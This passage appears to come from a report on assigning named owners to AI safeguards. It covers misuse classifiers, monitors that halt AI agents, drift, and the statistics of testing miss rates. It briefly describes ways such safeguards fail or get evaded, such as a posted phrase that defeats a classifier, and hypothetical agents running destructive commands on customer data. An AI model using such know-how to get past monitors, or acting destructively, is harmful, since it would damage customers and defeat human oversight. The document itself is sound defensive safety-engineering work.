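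The result was less clear for professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying and the experimenters' instructions may have added little. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. Whatever the explanation, appointing someone as an owner does not guarantee that she will feel or behave like one.

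In a smaller, later study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates used an automated aid to identify friends and enemies in a simulated battle. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. The study is a useful partial replication because the less reliable aid required more checking.

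In the other study, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Wilkins told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the amount shared and both partners' scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the change. People might try harder in a game when they think the results count.

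A much larger body of research concerns accountability between people. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this work in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asking when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical, and that most forms don't improve judgement. People need to know, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves. They should respect the people who will question them but not know those people's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

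Many workplaces fail these conditions. An owner whose manager wants to launch on Friday knows which answer the manager would like. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. If the owner also approved the monitor in January, admitting in March that it never worked would mean admitting her own mistake. A developer could reduce both pressures by having someone outside the product group question her and somebody else recheck her earlier approvals.

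### Answering for a process or an outcome

It also matters whether the owner answers for outcomes or for process. Under outcome accountability, a reviewer asks whether things turned out well, such as whether the monitor stopped every harmful command last year. Under process accountability, the reviewer asks whether the owner did her work properly, such as whether she checked the feed, investigated the fall in alarms and told the executive what she found.

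Tetlock and Mellers set out the arguments for each in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. They wrote about intelligence analysts, who also have to judge dangers from incomplete evidence. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so it can be unfair to blame an analyst for an event that nobody could have predicted. People also learn to manipulate the measure they are judged by. At the food company H. J. Heinz, managers received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. An owner who is judged by the number of harmful commands her monitor misses could likewise narrow the definition of "harmful".

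The main danger of process accountability is that staff may spend more effort on appearing rigorous than on understanding the problem. Livermore's copied filter report is an example. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen add that process accountability may help only when people have to weigh and combine all the available information. People have to do this to work out why a monitor is raising fewer alarms, but not to check whether a password has expired.

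A company can hold an owner accountable for both process and results. Tetlock and Mellers describe finance firms that reward profits but also limit the risks their staff may take to earn them. The owner of a monitor could answer for doing the agreed checks and for the results of regular tests, in which colleagues send the monitor harmful commands on an isolated copy of the system. Real attacks may be too rare to reveal much about the owner's work, but fifty planted commands a month would soon show whether the monitor was getting worse.

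The tests should also include harmless commands. Accountability may make someone more afraid of one type of error without making her better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. An owner who expects punishment for a missed attack can set her monitor to halt agents at the slightest suspicion. The monitor will miss fewer attacks, but it will also stop so much ordinary work that customers may demand a way to switch it off. A reviewer who counted only the missed attacks would wrongly conclude that accountability had improved the monitor.

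### How far the experiments resemble the job

Most of these experiments are short and involve students who have no stake in the result, while a named owner may look after the same monitor for five years. The students had to notice a gauge within seconds, whereas an owner has to notice gradual changes, remember old faults, and persuade busy people to act. Wilkins found few published studies of accountability when people work with automation, and he notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. An owner who expects questions every week may stay alert, or she may learn which answers satisfy the reviewer.

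Recent work on AI suggests that experiments on students exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies in which people relied too much on AI advice and four in which they did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, as they did in all four studies that found none. A qualified owner may therefore need less protection from automation bias than Skitka's students did.

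Long experience could have the opposite effect. In *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (Tech Policy Press), a researcher reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on two studies of people judging AI output, concludes that it is hard to help someone who knows that the system is usually right. An owner whose monitor has worked for eleven months is in that position.

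These experiments support the modest claim that people who expect to explain their accuracy sometimes check a machine more carefully. None of them compared a permanent owner with an equally skilled team or with an executive. The case for keeping one person with one system for years rests more on reports from places like Hanford and Los Alamos, and on the plausible idea that people notice changes in things they know well.

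### When each arrangement fits

A single engineer makes most sense as the owner of a safeguard when it changes often, its failure would be severe, and its condition is hard to judge from a few figures. A monitor for AI agents meets all three criteria, partly because every new model can change how well it works. The company also needs enough qualified people to provide a backup. If only one person understands the monitor, formally appointing her is still worthwhile, but training a second person is more urgent.

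Shared responsibility suits work that needs more expertise than one person has or immediate attention at any hour, such as responding to an attack on a sandbox. Each shift still needs a leader, and each longer-term problem needs someone to follow it after the shift ends. Otherwise, several engineers may see the same warning and all leave it for the next day.

One executive may be enough at a company with ten employees and two safeguards, if she understands both and checks them every week. At a large developer, an executive would depend on what others told her, so she shouldn't be the only named person. She is still the right person to answer for decisions that affect every safeguard, such as whether to release a model before the owners have finished testing.

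For a large developer with dangerous models, pairing an engineer with a senior executive seems best, with a team on call to handle emergencies. The pairing is most useful when repairs are expensive or when stopping the agents would cost the company a lot of money, because an engineer's warning is easiest to ignore then. The same executive can cover all twelve safeguards, with different engineers for each. The developer also needs someone who looks for dangerous combinations of safeguards and has the right to question any of the owners.

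## What changes when a subsystem is learned and not designed

An engineer can warn an executive about a safeguard only if she can tell what condition it is in. The Department of Energy (2003) expected its system engineers to know this, which was realistic for a ventilation fan because people had designed every part of it for a purpose. It is harder for a misuse classifier because its internal workings are learned in training.

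Suppose the classifier reads every request to a chatbot and scores how likely it is that the user wants help making a weapon. Ordinary software blocks any request that scores above 0.8. To build the classifier, engineers took a large language model, the "base model", and trained it further on 200,000 requests that people had labelled harmful or harmless. Training repeatedly adjusted the model's weights until its scores mostly matched the labels, without anyone writing a rule about nerve gas.

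### Requirements that don't lead to parts

An engineer can calculate how powerful a fan's motor and how large its blades must be to pull a certain amount of air through dirty filters. Anyone who later asks why the motor is that size can look up the calculation. But nobody can point to the weights that enable the classifier to recognise requests about nerve gas.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, which stored their knowledge as rules that people could read and correct. A neural network contains no such rules, so people can test how it behaves but can't look up what it has learned or, more worryingly, what it hasn't.

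For a learned subsystem, the owner traces the requirement to the training data instead of to a design. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers often treat requirements as something the data already contains. This is convenient for common cases but risky for rare ones, such as requests for help with nerve gas. The labels matter too. The guidance cites a model for diagnosing eye disease that made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. The owner of a misuse classifier should therefore be able to explain why a question about pesticide poisoning was labelled "harmless", much as a fan's engineer can explain the size of the motor.

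A measurable requirement also leaves out some of what people want. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the instruction to identify pedestrians becomes a requirement that the boxes the software draws around them be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary. "Block dangerous requests" might similarly become "score above 0.8 on nearly all of these 3,000 test requests". The owner has to remember that a classifier can pass this test and still let dangerous requests through.

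### Comparing the documents with the machine

An engineer can check whether a fan still matches its documents by opening the housing and comparing the plate on the motor with the drawing. If they match, she knows a good deal about what the fan will do.

Part of the owner's job is easier with a classifier than with a fan, because the owner can check more exactly whether it has changed. The classifier's weights are stored in a file, and a program can calculate a short "fingerprint" from that file. If the fingerprint matches the approved version's, the owner can be practically certain that none of the weights have changed.

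However, she learns much less from the match. It confirms that the company is running the classifier it approved, but not that this classifier recognises requests about nerve gas. Evidence for that comes from tests, so she also has to check the documents against fresh test results. And she needs records of whatever surrounds the weights, because if a colleague raised the blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, more dangerous requests would get through while the fingerprint stayed the same.

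### Failures that nobody can list in advance

A fan's bearing can seize, its belt can slip or its motor can lose power. An experienced engineer can write a fairly complete list of such failures, with the symptoms of each. A fan's performance also changes smoothly with temperature, so one that moves enough air at 20 degrees and at 30 will almost certainly do so at 25.

Learned subsystems don't offer that reassurance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from the weather. Testers try evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and rain, and find the network safe at all but three separate points. They then have to collect more data around those points to find where it becomes unsafe. A misuse classifier has far more possible inputs. It might catch a request in English and in French but miss it in a mixture of the two.

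The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of their safety. They also wrote that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail.

If a developer's classifier misses 60 of 3,000 test requests, that 2 per cent miss rate applies only to requests like the ones tested. People who want to get past the classifier will look for requests unlike those in the test, so 2 per cent is not the chance that it will miss the next real attempt.

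A list of failures is still worth keeping. Hawkins and colleagues call for an "erroneous behaviour log", in which developers record the wrong outputs they expect, so that they can design the rest of the system to cope with them. The classifier's log might include errors on requests in rare languages and on requests split across several messages. The owner should remember that the log covers only the failures people have thought of or found so far.

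### Deterioration without wear

Unlike a fan or a bearing, a classifier's weights do not wear out. A worn bearing vibrates a little more each month, so an engineer can plot the readings and replace it in time. Deterioration in ordinary equipment isn't always this easy to track. Livermore's demisters, for example, were corroding in a place that inspectors could hardly see.

A classifier gets worse when the world around it changes. The three regulators distinguish two ways this can happen. In "data drift", the training data no longer resembles what the system receives. For example, the chatbot might launch in Indonesia and get a fifth of its requests in a language the training data hardly covered. In "model drift", the model no longer reflects the thing it is supposed to represent. If weapon makers switch to a chemical that used to have only innocent uses, a question about it that deserved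 a low score last year may deserve a high one now.

Drift can be gradual or happen in an afternoon. If somebody on a popular forum posts a phrase that defeats the classifier, thousands of people could be trying it by evening. The classifier would still return a score for every request, as quickly as before. A dangerous request that it missed would look the same in the records as a harmless one, so an engineer who monitored only speed and error messages would see nothing wrong.

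If she looks at the requests as well as the scores, she can recover some of the visibility that a fan provides. Hawkins and colleagues recommend comparing new inputs statistically with the training data and monitoring the assumptions behind the tests. Their example is a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The chatbot's developer could similarly detect requests in languages that nobody has tested and send them to a slower check. It could also have people read a random sample of the requests that the classifier allowed.

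### Changes that spread

When a crew replaces the fan's motor, the engineer checks the motor, its mounting and its power supply, but she doesn't need to recheck the building's smoke detectors.

Suppose customers complain that the classifier keeps blocking chemistry homework. The developer adds 5,000 harmless chemistry questions to the training data and retrains the classifier, and the complaints stop. But the same weights handle every topic, so the retraining may also have unintentionally lowered the scores of requests about nerve gas or computer viruses. The three regulators warn that retraining can introduce new biases. It can also cause overfitting, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

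Hawkins and colleagues' method requires developers to repeat the whole deployment stage, including the tests of the complete system, for every update. This is a lot of work for a classifier that changes every two weeks, and a busy team will be tempted to test only the chemistry questions. Whoever approves the change should see results for every important kind of request.

A supplier can also change a safeguard without anyone at the developer touching it. The manufacturer of the fan can't alter a motor already bolted to the floor. But if the developer rents its base model and sends each request to the supplier over the internet, the supplier can replace the model overnight. This changes the safeguard even though the developer's code, documents and threshold stay the same. A contract for a fixed version helps until the supplier withdraws that version. The owner could also send the same few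 hundred test requests every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. This would cost little and would probably reveal a large change, though she would still need someone at the supplier to explain it.

Buyers can cause problems by using a model for a purpose its developers never tested. The three regulators give the example of a nuclear operator that has trained a camera system to spot fires in an auxiliary building. The operator might want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where the conditions are different. The earlier results, though true, could mislead the new room's engineer.

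### When several safeguards share a base model

Two fans that run off the same electrical supply both stop if that supply fails. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the nuclear regulators warn that AI systems in use at several reactor sites could fail this way too.

An AI developer can create the same weakness without noticing. It may use one base model for its misuse classifier, the filter that checks its chatbot's answers and the monitor that watches its agents, because that model is its best. If the model is bad at understanding a particular dialect or code, all three safeguards may be too.

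An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the classifier misses 5 per cent of dangerous requests and the filter misses 5 per cent of dangerous answers. The chance that both fail is the chance that the classifier fails multiplied by the chance that the filter fails *when the classifier already has*. If the misses are unrelated, that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 dangerous request in 400. But if the filter misses 60 per cent of the dangerous answers that follow a classifier miss, it is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 12 in 400. Each owner could still truthfully report that her safeguard catches 95 per cent, because the filter may still miss only 5 per cent of dangerous answers overall.

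A developer can measure how often its safeguards fail together by running the same difficult requests through all of them. If the overlap is large, the developer can build one safeguard on another company's model. That probably helps, but AI companies train on much of the same public text, so their models may share some blind spots. An ordinary software rule, such as one that stops an agent from connecting to outside networks, is more independent because it doesn't interpret language. The person who looks for dangerous combinations of safeguards therefore needs to know which base model each one uses.

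### Whether researchers can look inside instead

Interpretability methods are ways of finding out how a trained model produces its output. If they worked well enough, an owner could learn from the finished classifier what an engineer learns from a fan's drawings.

The nuclear regulators wrote in 2024 that it was "not currently feasible" to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. By contrast, they wrote, an operator can memorise the logic circuits of reactor controls and readily see when a circuit isn't working as expected.

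Narrower methods have had some success. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing eye disease that first produces a map of the eye, which doctors can inspect separately from the diagnosis. They also describe a neural network that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Researchers proved mathematically that the network would not give inconsistent alerts in the regions they checked. Such proofs are harder to use with images. A driver can infer little about what will happen in the rain from a proof that a result stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06. The same problem probably applies to language, since a user can completely reword a request without changing its meaning.

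A good way to judge any newer method is to see whether an owner can use it to predict which requests the classifier will miss before she tries them. A fan's engineer can use a drawing to predict what a smaller motor would do. Until a method allows similar predictions about a classifier, it is better used to suggest new tests than to replace existing ones.

Even a good explanation might come too late. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) notes that people may understand a very complex system only after the event, and that perhaps only a few specialists will understand it. An explanation that takes three experts a month is useful to an investigator, but it doesn't help an owner who has to decide within days whether the classifier is fit for use.

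### Limiting what a learned subsystem can do

The 2024 paper was international regulators' first joint work on principles for AI in the nuclear sector, according to the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024). The paper isn't binding, and it states that it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

The three regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. The hardest cases are those where a failure would be serious and a person has too little time to check the output. A misuse classifier that scores thousands of requests a minute would be one of these cases.

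Their main advice for such cases is to rely on the design of the whole system instead of the AI component. If conventional equipment limits the AI to outputs that are all safe, an unexpected failure does much less harm. For example, an AI program might adjust a fan's speed to save electricity, while a simple controller overrides any speed below the safe minimum. The program could still waste electricity, but it could not reduce airflow through the filters to an unsafe level, and the system engineer could concentrate on the controller.

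This works less well for the classifier. It can only allow or block a request, and either could be the wrong choice, so the developer can't confine it to a range of safe outputs. The developer can limit some of the consequences, for instance by not giving its agents the means to order chemicals. But if the answer itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, the developer can do little to limit the consequences once the chatbot has given it.

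The regulators accept that some failures would be so serious that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all. They also prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. For a misuse safeguard, that might be a list of forbidden words, which an engineer could understand completely, but so could people trying to get round it. Preferring simplicity makes sense when a simple device is enough, as it is for minimum airflow, but it is a weaker reason to give up a learned classifier that catches far more misuse.

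### AMLAS and newer standards

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed the AMLAS method to build a safety case for a learned component. In six stages, developers decide which safety requirements apply to the component, turn them into measurable requirements, specify and collect the data, train the model, verify it, and integrate it into the complete system. They record their evidence and assumptions at each stage, and return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem.

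The verification stage is especially useful for an owner. Hawkins and colleagues want the testers to be independent of the developers and to keep the test data from them, because developers who see the data are likely to fix those particular examples and leave the general weakness in place. A classifier's owner could ask who wrote the latest test requests and whether anyone on the training team had seen them.

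*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian-detection part of an automatic emergency brake. The method is thorough, calling for 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. But the Nimrod's safety case was also a large set of documents, and the people who signed it off hadn't read them. AMLAS mostly specifies activities and documents, so a company that uses it should still appoint someone to know what the documents contain.

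Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly about models that developers train on labelled examples before putting them into use. Their work suits the misuse classifier better than a system that keeps learning in use. Aviation guidance from the same period was narrower. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the European aviation regulator's first usable guidance on machine learning covered only applications that assist a human.

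In 2024 the nuclear regulators thought agreed AI standards for their industry were unlikely to be ready soon, and they advised operators to start from existing standards. The new European standard EN 18286 may lead a company to keep better records of its data and tests, but the company still has to decide how much evidence it needs to trust its classifier.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody can fully predict what a classifier will do, it may seem unfair to make anyone answer for it. Matthias gave this worry its best-known form. His argument has two premises:

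1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for something only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and was able to act differently.
2. A learning machine can do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator was able to predict or control.

Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do, a problem known as the responsibility gap. He also thinks that society cannot realistically give up these machines, so it will have to find a way to deal with the gap.

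One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so they aren't simply faults that a better programmer would have removed.

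Matthias's second premise fits the lift better than the classifier. Developers usually leave a classifier's weights alone between updates, so they can test the same version they use. They can't foresee every mistake, but they can learn roughly how often the classifier fails on various kinds of request. Matthias seems too strict when he dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. An engineer can't guarantee that a fan will start either, but it is still fair to ask her what she did about a known 2 per cent failure rate.

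### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for deciding to use an unpredictable machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car company manager who allows a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. She can be to blame for taking that risk even if she did not foresee the particular crash. They are less sure that this applies to developers, who have less power over such decisions.

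This is a strong reply when the person knew about the risk or should have known. It mainly supports naming an executive, because she decides whether to launch the chatbot. She still needs an engineer to tell her about the classifier's weaknesses, though.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that society accepts that nobody is to blame in such cases, and could accept the same for AI if developers had made the risk as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss this argument and agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object to letting technical experts alone decide what counts as a reasonable precaution. Their objection seems right, because engineers have had much longer to agree on reasonable care for bridges than for classifiers.

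### Accepting responsibility in advance

People might also close the gap by agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. Matthias describes something like this for ordinary machines. An operator who starts one according to the manufacturer's specification signals that she accepts responsibility for it. This is reasonable because she can learn from the manual how the machine will behave.

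A classifier's owner has no such manual, so it matters what responsibility she is accepting. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend doesn't, despite doing nothing wrong. Similarly, an owner can agree to explain every serious failure, and a company can agree to compensate the victims. But an agreement can't make her blameworthy for something she had no way of knowing or preventing. Her agreement also means little if she would have lost her job by refusing, or if she has no testers and nobody responds to her requests.

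### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are four gaps, of which Matthias described only one, and that organisations can have them even without machines that learn. The last two columns of the table apply their distinctions to the classifier.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What a named owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The classifier misses a code that a user invented that morning | Very little, since her appointment doesn't put her at fault |
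| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A product manager can't say why the company trusts the classifier in Thai | Explain the evidence and its limits |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A benefits office uses the classifier to block messages and can't tell claimants why | Give the facts to the official, who still has to answer publicly |
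| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and who are able and willing to do it | Three teams each assume that another one tests new languages | A great deal, if she has the time and authority |

A named owner is most useful for the active responsibility gap, because the owner is named before anything has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a remedy fairly close to named ownership. They want organisations to design their systems so that at least one person involved in design, development or use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do, understands that others may rightly hold her responsible, and is capable of doing what the role requires. They write "at least one", so a team could meet this condition too.

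It is fair to hold the owner of a misuse classifier accountable for what she knew, what she tried to find out and what she did about it. If a user defeats the classifier with a code he has just invented, she should be able to explain how the request got through and what tests she has added since. If 40,000 people have been using the chatbot in Thai and she never asked for tests in Thai, she deserves some blame, provided she had the time and staff to arrange them. If she asked for the tests and an executive launched the Thai version without waiting for the results, the executive should answer for that decision.

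## Listing the safety functions and defining when each one works

Asking an owner why nobody tested her classifier in Thai is fair only if the company had already decided that it relies on the classifier in Thai. To make such decisions, the company needs a list of its safety functions and a written standard for judging whether each one works. The examples below return to the company whose monitor, now a learned one, watches AI agents on its customers' servers. The company and all its figures are invented.

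### From a harm to a list of owners

The company starts by describing a harm in enough detail that somebody could trace how it would happen. "An agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, and patients miss their treatment" is specific enough, unlike "An agent misbehaves." The company can collect such harms from its own and other companies' incidents, and from its customers, who often know best what they can't do without.

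Next, the company traces the harm from beginning to end and lists the functions it relies on to stop it. To delete the records, the agent needs permission to change them and must then issue a delete command, which the monitor may halt. If the command runs anyway, somebody may be able to restore the records from a backup. The list will probably include functions that people don't usually think of as AI safety, such as the nightly backup, which the IT department may run mainly in case a disk fails.

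The company then marks the functions whose loss would matter. Nuclear safety analysts estimate how bad an accident would be if the fans and other active controls did nothing, and the company should similarly consider losing all its safeguards at once. Considering the loss of only one at a time can make each safeguard look dispensable. Without the monitor, the hospital would lose only a day's changes because the backup has the rest, and it would probably lose nothing without the backup because the monitor would halt the command. The hospital would lose everything if both were missing.

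The list should also record where each function applies. Before its July incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader rule that covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) with tools, for models above a certain capability level.

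The company then draws a boundary around the subsystem that performs each marked function. The monitor's boundary could start where a command leaves the agent and end where the agent has stopped, so it would include the code that halts agents as well as the monitor's own program.

The list of dependencies covers everything the function needs from outside the boundary. For the monitor, these include the feed of commands, the computers it runs on, the base model and the people who read its alerts. The inspectors' checklist in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Systems Management Review Criteria Review and Approach Document* (2023) covers whether support systems such as electric power would be adequate in accident conditions. This check is also useful for AI. The monitor's computers may cope easily on an ordinary day, but an agent stuck in a loop could issue thousands of commands a minute,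 and the monitor might fall behind when the company needed it.

Finally, the company decides which functions need their own owner. The monitor does, because it changes often and its condition is hard to judge. Simpler functions can share an owner, as long as each marked function has exactly one name beside it. Part of the company's list might look like this:

| Function or shared component | If the company lost it | Depends on | Owner |
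|---|---|---|---|
| Limit which records an agent can change | One mistake could reach every customer's data | Access settings, password store | Its own |
| Halt an agent before a destructive command runs | Customers would lose up to a day's changes | Command feed, base model, computers, reviewers | Its own |
| Restore lost records | Any loss would be permanent | Backup storage, passwords that agents can't use | Its own |
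| Warn the customer after a loss | The hospital would find out when patients arrived | Contact list, on-call staff | Same as for restoring records |
| Command feed (shared) | The monitor would miss commands, and investigators would have no record of them | Log servers | Its own |

### Functions that cross teams, and components that several functions share

Halting an agent takes three teams. One supplies the feed of commands, another maintains the monitor, and a third runs the code that stops agents. The company should appoint an owner for the whole function and have her test it end to end. For example, a program could send a harmless command every hour that the monitor is set to treat as destructive, then check that the test agent stops.

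If the monitor had lost a random tenth of the commands, hourly tests would have about a 92 per cent chance of exposing the problem within a day. They could miss it for much longer if the lost commands were all of one type that the tests didn't include. A better check for this fault is whether the number of commands the agents sent matches the number the monitor read.

Each team should also write down what it will supply. The team in charge of the feed might promise to deliver every command within a second and to warn the monitor's owner before changing the format. The owner can then check whether the team keeps that promise without understanding everything it does.

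A shared component needs its own entry and owner in the list. The feed is one example, because the company uses it for the monitor, for investigating incidents and for billing. Reactors have similar shared equipment, such as emergency diesel generators and cooling water systems. Under guidance from the NRC, the US reactor regulator, any equipment that a required safety system needs in order to work must also be operable, even if the plant's technical specifications don't mention that equipment.

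The company could similarly count every function that depends on the feed as inoperable when the feed fails, until that function's owner shows otherwise. The feed also has to meet the strictest of its users' requirements. Billing might tolerate an hour's delay, but the monitor can't halt a command that it reads an hour late.

### Writing an operability statement

An operability statement sets out when a subsystem counts as working and what people must do when it doesn't. The monitor's might be:

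| Part | Entry for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Function | Halt an agent before it runs a command that would destroy or corrupt a customer's data |
| Conditions of use | Agents running the current model version, on the types of server in the test set, at up to 50 commands a second |
| Measurable criteria | Reads every command; misses fewer than 1 per cent of destructive commands, with 95 per cent confidence; raises false alarms on at most 0.1 per cent of harmless ones; staff review every alert the same day |
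| Test interval | Count commands and test the halt every hour; measure the miss rate monthly and before any change to the monitor or the agents' model |
| Action | If the monitor fails any criterion, or nobody can show that it meets them, the shift manager removes the agents' permission to delete or overwrite data within 30 minutes |

The conditions of use keep people from relying on a test result where it doesn't apply. If a customer connects a new type of server, nobody has shown that the monitor works with it, even if last week's test went well.

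The 1 per cent criterion should depend on how much harm the missed commands would cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that AI developers lack a systematic way to estimate risk from safeguard tests, and works through an argument that connects the two. In a very rough version for the invented company, its agents attempt about 50 destructive commands a year, so a monitor that misses 1 per cent of them would let one through every two years on average. If the company's customers couldn't accept that, even with the backups, 1 per cent is too high.

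Department of Energy inspectors look for a clear link between a test's acceptance criteria and the safety documents. The yearly inspection of Livermore's demisters lacked such a link.

A fault that begins just after a test can last until the next one, so the test interval is roughly how long the company is willing to rely on a broken monitor. It therefore makes sense to run simple checks every hour, and the more demanding test once a month and whenever there are changes.

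As at a reactor, the company should decide in advance what action is required. OpenAI now has such a rule for alerts. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue.

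The invented company applies the same principle to the monitor itself. The required action is milder than a shutdown, since agents can still read data and draft changes for a person to approve. People may be more willing to follow a rule that keeps part of the service running for customers.

### Testing for a miss rate below 1 per cent

To measure the miss rate, the owner runs a set of destructive commands on an isolated copy of the system and counts how many the monitor fails to halt. Even if the monitor halts them all, the result is reliable only if she tried enough commands.

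Imagine a monitor that is just bad enough to fail because it misses exactly 1 per cent. It catches any one command with probability 0.99. If the test commands are independent, it catches *n* of them in a row with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 100 commands that is about 0.37, so even this bad monitor would often get a perfect score. For 298 commands the probability is still slightly above 0.05. For 299 it is:

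0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A monitor that misses 1 per cent or more therefore has less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on 299 commands, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means here. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that this particular monitor is good, which would also depend on what the owner knew about it before the test.

Doctors have a shortcut for this calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons who had seen no complications in *n* operations to take 3/*n* as the upper limit of the risk, provided that *n* is more than 30. For 299 cases, that gives almost exactly 1 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same figure of 299 for tests for harmful answers from AI models. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 cases, and 0.01 per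 cent about 30,000.

Suppose the monitor misses two of the 299 commands, or 0.67 per cent. This result doesn't justify a pass, because it can't rule out a true miss rate of 1 per cent. A monitor with that rate would miss two or fewer about 42 per cent of the time.

To find the upper bound, the owner looks for the miss rate *p* at which two or fewer misses would happen only 5 per cent of the time. She adds the chances of no misses, one miss and two misses:

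(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ + 299*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁸ + 44,551*p*²(1 − *p*)²⁹⁷ = 0.05

There are 299 ways to choose the one command that the monitor misses, and 44,551 ways to choose two. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.021, a miss rate of about 2.1 per cent. The owner can't rule out a rate that high, so the monitor fails and the agents lose their permission to delete or overwrite data.

A test that allows no misses often fails good monitors. A monitor that misses only 0.1 per cent of commands, a tenth of the rate the criterion allows, would still fail about a quarter of the time. If the owner used 628 commands and allowed up to two misses, she would have the same 95 per cent confidence, and that monitor would pass about 97 per cent of the time. The extra 329 commands are probably worth running if a failed test restricts every customer's agents.

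But she has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If she repeated the 299-command test with new commands until the monitor passed, a monitor that misses 1 per cent of commands would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

The test commands also need to be independent. If a program generates them from a few templates, a monitor that misses one will probably miss others like it, so each extra command adds less information. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. For groups of ten similar cases with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the owner divides the number of cases by 1.9, so 299 commands count as only about 157 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but it quickly shows when a test set is much too small. For the final bound, Kaur recommends a statistical model of the grouping.

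### A thousand false alarms a day

The company's agents take a million actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of them, the number of alerts is:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 a day

Reviewing a day's 1,000 alerts at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate on alerts for six hours of a shift, the company needs 14 reviewers working every day of the year. It has three, and the statement requires them to review every alert the same day, so the monitor could meet its criteria for misses and false alarms and still be inoperable.

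With 50 destructive commands a year and 365,000 false alarms, only about one alert in 7,300 would concern a real danger. Security teams face similar odds. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

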